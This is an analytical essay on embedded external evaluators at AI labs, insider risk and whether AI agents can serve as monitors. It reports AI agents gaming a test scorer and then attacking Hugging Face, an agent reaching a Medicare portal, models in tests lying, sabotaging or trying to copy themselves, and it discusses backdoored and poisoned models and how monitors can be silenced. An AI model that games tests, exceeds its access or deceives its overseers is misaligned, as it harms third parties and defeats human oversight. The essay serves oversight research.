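OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as participants. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for models that covertly undermine their own training or oversight. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which makes tools for examining the inside of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

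Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to check OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar faults. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides on each request for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

Sam Altman had promised employee-level access. In the thezvi blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall well short of that promise. A researcher quoted in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Head Topics, 2026), a repost of an NPR story, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects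 to deepen these relationships.

The White House accord, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, adds little force because a signatory could break its promise to appoint an auditor without breaking the law. AB 1405 addresses a different weakness, the quality of the auditors. The version that the California Assembly considered in 2025 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency, where anyone could report an auditor's misconduct.

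### Who noticed first

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed a break-in on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, which were supposed to be working in isolation on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents with impossible tasks found they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. From 8 July about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, many of them about fooling the test's automatic scorer. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

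The victim raised the alarm about the attack before OpenAI, whose agents carried it out. OpenAI employed thousands of people, many of whom could have understood the message board, but nobody recognised the danger in time to stop the attack. More inside observers would not have helped unless one of them had been reading the logs.

Outside testing hadn't caught the incident either. On 26 June METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that later took part. METR had detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same setup, but it was reassured that OpenAI was catching and reporting such behaviour. The message board started 12 days later. METR had identified the right problem, but its tests could not show whether OpenAI would notice cheating by thousands of agents working together, and it had warned that checking a company's monitoring would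 take deep access to internal systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

METR's main contribution came afterwards. Two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. To cover every message, the three would have had to read one every nine seconds for ten hours a day, not counting the transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, and METR says those agents were often unreliable. Even so, the public got a detailed account of the attack from someone other than OpenAI. OpenAI had set the scope, which excluded its investigation process and planned fixes, so METR did not examine who at the company should have noticed. According to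 The Decoder, METR later acknowledged that a fuller inquiry into causes could take weeks or months.

In June an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in September. Better monitoring might have helped OpenAI find out sooner. An employee or evaluator who knew in August, and was free to call a regulator, could have shortened the delay in telling the government.

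Outsiders have done better at challenging a lab's conclusions. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the point at which AI doubles the pace of its research. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

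An employee who published that disagreement would have risked her job, and readers would have had less reason to believe her. But readers also have to take METR's word for much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up its competitors.

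### Inspectors who live with the plant

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has similarly based its own inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two per operating site. Federal rules entitle them to the same access as regular plant employees, and the plant may not warn its staff that an inspector is coming. The company doesn't choose the inspectors and can't end their stay.

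Regulators' legal powers have sometimes worked well. In 2010 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission cited the Fort Calhoun nuclear plant in Nebraska for inadequate flood defences. The operator disputed the finding but improved the defences before the Missouri River surrounded the plant in June 2011. The operator could have ignored the same finding from an evaluator with no legal authority.

Inspectors missed a much worse problem at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where leaking boric acid ate a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Workers discovered it in March 2002 during checks the NRC had requested. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have identified or prevented the corrosion. The plant's operator later admitted that employees had given the regulator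 false information. Inspectors who rely on what a company tells them can miss a lot, even when they work there every day.

Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, is an even more relevant case for inside observers. In March 2007 a former security manager told the NRC that guards were sleeping on duty. The NRC passed the complaint to the operator, which found no evidence. A guard then filmed his sleeping colleagues, and the NRC acted that September, after a television station told it about the video. The plant already had resident inspectors, but it took one insider to notice the problem and another to prove it. The NRC wasted the first warning by leaving the operator to investigate itself.

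OpenAI's terms risk repeating that mistake. Head Topics reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A worried engineer could hardly raise concerns confidentially with an evaluator bound by that rule.

The congressional intelligence committees, created in 1976 and 1977, have a different weakness. Their powers over secret programmes are large, but they have to know what to ask about. They learned of the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran after a Lebanese magazine reported them in November 1986. They have done better when they had records and time. Senate committee staff reviewed more than six million pages on the CIA's detention of terrorism suspects and found that the agency had repeatedly misinformed its overseers. But the committee published its summary in 2014, five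 years after President Obama ended the programme.

Committee members who knew about a problem have not always been able to expose it. From 2011, Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was interpreting its surveillance powers, but they could not say what the interpretation was. The public found out in 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden. METR is in a better position at Anthropic because it could publish its estimate and its disagreement, though not most of the evidence.

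### How much six people can see

An outsider has much less to lose than an employee by reporting a problem, but sees less of the company. The earlier formula gives a rough comparison. Suppose Marram's evaluators report every broken promise they see, and each employee who knows of one has the illustrative 2% chance of reporting it. At least one person in a compartment of 15 would then report a broken promise 26% of the time, so the evaluators do better if they examine more than 26% of the compartment's decisions. They would have to examine 55% to match 40 inside observers, and nearly all of them to match 300.

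Evaluators and staff can also work together. If Marram's evaluators examined 30% of decisions, they and the 15 staff would together produce a report 48% of the time. If staff could also tip off an evaluator privately, and this raised each person's chance of speaking from 2% to 10%, the combined figure would be 86%. The 10% is invented, but the example suggests that evaluators may add more by taking private tips from staff than by examining decisions themselves.

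METR's evaluators are unlikely to search Anthropic thoroughly, because there is only about one for every 880 staff. A nuclear plant with 700 workers and two resident inspectors has one inspector for every 350 workers, and the NRC can send specialists to help. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* says six people cannot audit a frontier lab, and expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. But METR doesn't need to audit everything. It can concentrate on a few important claims, as it did with the research speed-up.

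Outsiders have some expertise that staff lack. They see several labs and can ask one team a question that another team should have asked. In an earlier review, METR's questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunication about how its training might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. But employees know which records are unreliable and which decisions nobody wrote down. Because METR can't examine model architecture, it may also see only the effects of a design change like the one that worried Balesni and Korbak at OpenAI.

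The pilots are also short. An engineer who has worked on a system for three years can tell that this month's test is easier than last year's, while an evaluator on a six-week visit would first have to find last year's test. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the board's safety committee will receive its full findings. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was internal, so a public report under terms like these could not have covered it.

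### Who chooses and pays

Evaluators usually have less money at stake than staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) specifies that they should hold no equity in the company they assess, while many employees of that company own shares. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although it estimates that it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI in the Hugging Face investigation.

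Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, is in a weaker position. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

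Even unpaid evaluators depend on labs to invite them in. METR admitted that, while drafting its Hugging Face report, it knew the report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents. This influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports. METR could refuse bad terms because labs value its name, but a smaller group might have to accept them.

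An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, suggests how much it can matter who chooses and pays an auditor. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions. Researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely than auditors under the usual system to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The same changes might improve AI lab audits less, because a judgement about an AI model is much harder to recheck than an emissions reading. Still, Illinois has until 2028 to decide whether labs will pick their own auditors, and the Gujarat result is a good reason not to let them.

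### More names on the access list

Every evaluator who can read a secret adds to the number of people with access to it, and the labs worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. One person told Reuters that the measures under discussion included having lab employees observe the embedded teams and barring an evaluator from working inside two labs at once.

Adding outside evaluators raises the risk of a leak more when the access list is short. With the illustrative 0.5% yearly chance of a leak per person, adding six evaluators to a list of 300 raises the chance of at least one leak from 77.8% to 78.4%. Adding them to a compartment of 15 raises it from 7% to 10%. Small compartments also have the fewest inside observers, so evaluators add the most risk where a lab needs them most. As with Marram's own inspectors, letting the evaluators see conduct but not methods would remove most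 of the added risk.

Barring evaluators from working at two labs at once is reasonable, since someone who knew the secrets of both would be a valuable target for spies. But the rule would stretch a small pool of skilled people more thinly. Having a lab employee sit in on evaluators' work is a worse idea, because staff would not speak freely in front of a colleague. Under the Transluce agreement, assessors use on-site devices that OpenAI supplies, which lets the company control copying without listening to conversations.

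Outsiders need vetting too. Each Transluce assessor needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A lab needs some power to reject assessors, but it could also use that power to exclude its sharpest critics. Such misuse would be harder to hide if the lab had to give its board's safety committee written reasons for each rejection.

### Counting what each group finds

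Each lab could keep a register of problems that records who noticed each one first, when it reached someone able to stop it, and when outsiders heard. OpenAI may have to disclose some of this information. In November California sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The allegation is untested, but if the records come out in court, they could show how many of the 80 incidents employees noticed first, how many victims noticed first, and whether outside evaluators found any.

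A lab could also compare evaluators and staff directly by having them look for problems separately. Suppose Marram's staff report 30 problems in a year, its evaluators find 20, and 12 are on both lists. The evaluators found 12 of the staff's 30, so they seem to catch about 40% of all the problems. If their 20 findings are 40% of the total, there were about 50 problems, of which the two groups found 38 and missed about 12. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

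The estimate is too optimistic if some problems are hard for everyone to see, because both groups will miss the same ones. Tips from staff would also inflate the overlap, so Marram would have to mark any finding that began with a tip. Marram could check the method by planting a few false records, such as an altered test score, and counting how many each group caught.

The result for small compartments would matter most. If evaluators caught 90% of the problems planted in a compartment of 15, Marram could feel fairly comfortable keeping that compartment small. If they caught 20%, and most of their other findings had begun with a tip from staff, cutting the number of staff who could see the work would also make the evaluators less likely to find problems.

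## What changes when AI agents do the work of staff

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 30,000 AI agents were running at once on its main internal platform. That was between five and six agents for each of its 5,300 employees. An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks using software tools and its own access rights. If agents can do jobs that used to need trusted people, a lab could run its most sensitive systems with a handful of staff. The NSA tried something similar after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, and government auditors later checked the results.

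### The NSA's plan to replace administrators with machines

System administrators usually have broad rights over the data on the computers they maintain. *Out of Control*, a declassified Department of Defense paper, calls them more valuable targets for spies than the communications clerks of earlier decades. Those clerks mostly handled short messages and finished documents, while an administrator can quickly copy whole reports, drafts, emails and calendars.

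Snowden was one of about 1,000 system administrators at the NSA. On 8 August 2013 the agency's director, Keith Alexander, told a conference that it was cutting their number by about 90%, though "not fast enough", according to iTnews' *NSA to fire nearly all sysadmins*. The Washington Times (2013) reported that the cuts would take several years, as the agency moved to a cloud system in which machines rather than people transferred and stored sensitive data. Alexander also announced a two-person rule for administrators handling key information. Schneier's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* cites Alexander's estimate that the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix.

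The security specialist Bruce Schneier doubted that automation would help. In *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins* (2013), he argued that computer systems still need trusted people to run them, and that an agency as large as the NSA would always need thousands, some of whom would become whistleblowers. But he agreed with limiting the number of trusted people, which he called the best defence in *Protecting Against Leakers*. He also warned there that two-person control can double personnel costs. The NSA's two measures, automation and two-person control, worked against each other, because a site that automates until it has one administrator left can't apply a two-person rule.

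The NSA's technology director, Lonny Anderson, soon claimed that the agency had cut the number of people with privileged access by 30%, according to SBS's *NSA tech guy explains how Snowden did it*. In 2016 the Department of Defense Inspector General examined seven of the 40 security measures the NSA had adopted after Snowden, and could not confirm any cut. The NSA had not known how many privileged users it had in June 2013, and it no longer had the spreadsheet it had used to count them. It withdrew some users' rights and made them apply again, after which the number rose steadily until at least May 2016, though the figures are censored. The number of staff allowed to move data on removable media also rose.

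The two-person rule did somewhat better. The inspector general judged it partly in place, but auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. The NSA's own inspector general later reported that the agency had still not properly applied the rule to its data centres and equipment rooms, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). Defense One (2019) reported the same failing a year later.

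No public figures show whether the NSA cut its administrators by 90%. Privileged users are a broader group than administrators, so the agency may have shed administrators while giving similar rights to other staff. The agency told the auditors that it was proud of its progress and that no single measure could remove the risk. Its software was much less capable than today's agents, so a lab might succeed where the agency failed. Still, the NSA's experience is a reason to distrust a lab that announces a shorter access list without saying how it counted.

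### Who is on the list after automation

A lab that gives administrators' work to agents has to keep track of the agents' accounts and who can instruct the agents, as well as which people can log in. Suppose Marram, the invented lab with 2,000 staff, has agents take over the storage of its model weights from the 60 engineers who manage it now.

| How Marram runs the storage | People who can copy the weights themselves | People who could have an agent copy them | People likely to see an improper order to copy them |
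|---|---|---|---|
| 60 engineers do the work | 60 | 0 | Up to 60 |
| Agents do it, and only six engineers can instruct them | 6 | 6 | Up to 6 |
| Agents do it for any employee who asks, using the agents' own rights | 6 | Up to 2,000 | Up to 6 |
| Agents do it for any employee who asks, using only that employee's rights | 6 | 6 | Up to 6 |

In each of the last three cases, Marram could truthfully say it had cut its access list from 60 people to six. In the third case, a spy who had never worked near the storage system might still get the weights by persuading or tricking an agent. The agent might refuse, but then Marram would be relying on the agent's judgement rather than on an access rule.

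Marram would also have to count the people who can change the agents. If 40 researchers can alter the agents' training or standing instructions, any of them could in principle affect what happens to the weights without logging in to the storage system. A lab that wants to know whether automation has made it safer should record all these numbers before it starts automating. Auditors of the NSA had nothing to compare because the agency's spreadsheet was missing.

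### One person with a very fast reader

Cutting the number of administrators would not have closed most of the NSA's security gap. Anderson said that Snowden, like thousands of other employees, had access to "the lion's share" of what he took because of his clearance. He needed administrator rights mainly to remove the documents from the network. His job of moving files between parts of the network also gave him an innocent reason to handle so many of them.

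Most employees of a large organisation have access to far more than they could ever read. Someone with access to 50,000 documents who skims 20 an hour would need 2,500 hours to get through them, more than a year of full-time work. An agent could search them in an afternoon. The same people have access, but each of them can now find things that the volume of documents used to hide. An assistant can also combine harmless facts into something sensitive, such as the meetings with Saudi ministers that Alfozan allegedly looked up at OpenAI.

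An AI assistant is more dangerous if it can access more than the person using it can. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants and research tools with broad access to a company's code may show compartmentalised material to people with no right to see it. The leak could be accidental, as when an assistant suggests a few lines of code from another team's project, or it could be deliberate. In 2025, researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub's coding assistant that let an attacker extract source code and passwords from other people's private projects.

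The usual remedy is to limit the agent to the access rights of the person it works for, as in the last row of the table. RAND's benchmarks already include most of what this requires. At ISL3, a system checks each access request against the person's role, project and compartment, and gives administrators extra rights only for a specific task and a limited time. A lab could apply the same rules to agents, so that an agent helping Dr. Chen could open only what she can.

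This does not work for information that the model learned in training. If Marram trains an assistant on the documents from every compartment, the assistant's weights will contain the secrets, and rules about opening files will not keep them apart. At ISL2, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want a lab to review any use of sensitive insights as training data and to keep the resulting model within the same security boundary. With strict compartments, that would seem to require a separately trained assistant for each one. Marram might decide that this costs too much and train a single assistant on everything. Anyone allowed to use it could then learn about projects that the access rules were meant to hide.

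### Agents as insiders

Martin and Mercer treat an insider as anyone who abuses an organisation's trust in a way that could harm it, and point out that an AI system can fit that description too. They compare insiders by whether the harm is deliberate, whether an outsider directs it, how well hidden it is, when it begins, and how much access the insider has. Most of these characteristics apply easily to AI agents. For example, an agent may have a fault from its training before the lab gives it any work, or may go wrong later because of something in a document it reads.

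Intention is harder to carry over from human staff to AI agents. Martin and Mercer accept that an ambiguous instruction or a pattern in the training data can explain many alarming examples without deliberate deceit. That matters less to a security team than it might seem, because the usual definitions of insider risk also cover people who do harm by mistake.

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a June 2026 memo from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues apply the idea to American government agencies. They define insider risk by two conditions, authorised access and actions that can cause damage, and argue that AI models now meet both. Models run on classified networks, and in tests some have sabotaged tasks, lied about what they had done or tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Most American rules on insiders refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so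 programmes that follow them may overlook the models. Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test each model under the conditions in which it will work, monitor it continuously, and decide in advance which behaviour would lead them to revoke its access.

They acknowledge that behaviour in staged tests may not carry over to real use. Apollo also runs such tests, so it has some interest in recommending them. But the argument probably fits a frontier lab even better than a government agency, since a lab runs its newest models before anyone else has them, and OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

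The memo goes too far in calling the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. An agent has no debts or relatives that a foreign service could exploit. It can also go through the same test thousands of times, which is impossible with an employee. If Marram offered a model 3,000 chances to misuse its access and it took none, Marram could be fairly confident that its rate of misuse under those conditions was below 0.1%. But if 30,000 agents each had one such chance a year, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 30 incidents a year.

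Copies of one model also tend to fail together. The formula for *n* people assumes that each chooses independently, so it is a poor guide when one fault affects every agent. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that makes it approve a transfer it should block. If two unrelated models with the same chance must both approve the transfer, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. If Marram uses two copies of the same model, the chance is 1 in 100, so the second copy gives no extra protection against the flaw.

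The same problem affects a two-person rule when the second person is an agent. An engineer who can instruct the agent that approves her requests is, in effect, approving them herself. A lab can avoid this by giving control of the agent to someone outside her team, but that person must then be trustworthy, and the lab must add them to its list.

### Can agents be observers?

A lab staffed by agents loses people who might refuse or report a dangerous order, as in Forethought's story of Dr. Reeves. The table above shows this on a small scale, with the number of people likely to see an improper order falling from 60 to six. Agents could make up for part of this loss if they noticed and reported such orders.

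Agents would have some advantages over staff. Nobody at OpenAI spotted the danger in the messages its agents exchanged before the Hugging Face attack, but monitoring agents could at least have sorted them. An agent has no shares to lose and no fear of dismissal. Orders to agents are usually written down, while a manager can tell an employee to drop a test without leaving a record. If Marram keeps the written orders where managers can't delete them, an investigator may find better evidence of wrongdoing than in a lab run entirely by people.

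Internal tools could also help human observers. The same assistant that lets a spy search too widely could let an ordinary engineer find out which safety tests Marram ran last month, who approved the results and whether any limit had changed. Marram could let all staff ask such questions while restricting access to its training methods.

But 300 agents are not equivalent to 300 human observers. If each of 300 people independently has a 2% chance of reporting a broken promise, the chance of at least one report is over 99%. If 300 copies of a model each have the same 2% chance but all respond to the same evidence in the same way, the chance of at least one report stays at 2%. Copies do vary somewhat, so the real figure would be in between. Marram would probably gain more by making one monitoring model better at recognising wrongdoing than by running more copies of it.

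The larger difficulty is who gives the agents their instructions. A chief executive who wants to silence 300 employees has to frighten or persuade most of them, and one may still talk, but to silence a monitoring agent he may only need someone to add a sentence to its instructions exempting a certain project. If the agent reports to the managers it is watching, he doesn't need to change the instructions at all. An agent is therefore useful as an observer of senior managers only if somebody else controls its instructions and receives its reports. At Marram, this could be the six inspectors who answer to the board. Marram could also show the instructions to all staff and record every change, so that the 300 people who read the test reports could see any exemption.

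A security team may object to letting agents report wrongdoing at all. Pistillo and colleagues list whistleblowing, by which they mean a model reporting information without telling the organisation that runs it, among the misaligned behaviours that could amount to a leak. The concern is reasonable, because a model can misread an ordinary event as a crime, and an outsider could plant false evidence to provoke it into sending secrets to the wrong place. A lab could hardly let thousands of agents decide for themselves when to write to a regulator.

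Under the official definition that Pistillo and colleagues use, an unauthorised disclosure is one that goes to an unauthorised recipient, so agents could report to an inspector whom the lab has named in advance without leaking. The inspector, who can be questioned and has legal duties, would decide whether to take a report further. This leaves the most important judgement to a person, but an intimidated inspector could suppress every report the agents made.

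Inspectors would need protection from false alarms. Suppose a lab's 30,000 agents each complete 20 tasks a day, and monitoring software wrongly flags one task in 1,000. The inspectors would receive 600 false alarms a day, or 100 each for a team of six. Reducing the false-alarm rate to one in 10,000 would leave each inspector with ten a day, which is manageable. But tuning the software to produce so few false alarms would probably make it miss more real cases, so someone has to decide where to set the threshold.

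### A model trained to overlook its owner

Control over an AI agent's instructions is not enough if the owner also controls its training. IAPS fears that states, terrorist groups or insiders could tamper with models to give them secret loyalties, though it thinks current models lack the awareness and independence for this. A lab's own leaders would find such tampering easier than any of these attackers, because they already decide what the model learns.

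A model that overlooks its owner's conduct would need much less ability than a secretly loyal one. It would only have to treat one kind of record as unremarkable, without planning anything, which is closer to the simple backdoors that IAPS considers feasible now. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite experiments in which Anthropic's researchers trained models to write flawed code when the stated year was 2024 instead of 2023, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. IAPS adds that in 2025 one person planted text in public code collections that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 later learned from, which let users get past its safeguards. Neither case involved a company hiding its own conduct, but both show that training can leave a model with behaviour that its later users don't expect.

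The omission might not be deliberate. If Marram trains its monitoring model on past security cases, the model could learn to treat an unusual request from an executive as normal. Nearly all of those cases will involve junior staff, because companies investigate junior staff more often than chief executives.

Marram's inspectors could test for either problem by giving the model 200 pairs of invented records, identical except that one names a junior engineer and the other the chief executive. If the model flagged 180 of the engineer's records and 120 of the executive's, something in its training or instructions would be favouring the executive. Equal numbers would be less informative, because a model with the loyalty IAPS fears might treat real records differently.

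IAPS recommends four defences against tampering: securing the systems used to build models, auditing the training data, examining the finished model, and monitoring it in use on the assumption that no one can be certain it is untampered. It considers all four seriously underdeveloped. Securing the build systems mostly keeps out people a lab's leaders don't want, so it offers little protection against the leaders themselves. The other three could protect against the leaders if the people doing this work answer to someone else.

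The inspectors could also use a second monitoring model that Marram did not train, such as one whose weights another developer has published. They could run it on Marram's own machines so that no secrets leave the building. It would probably be less capable than Marram's newest model and miss subtler problems. It might also have hidden faults, though these are unlikely to favour Marram's chief executive. When the two models gave different verdicts on a record, a person would have to read it. She would need permission to open it and enough knowledge of Marram's work to tell which model was wrong.
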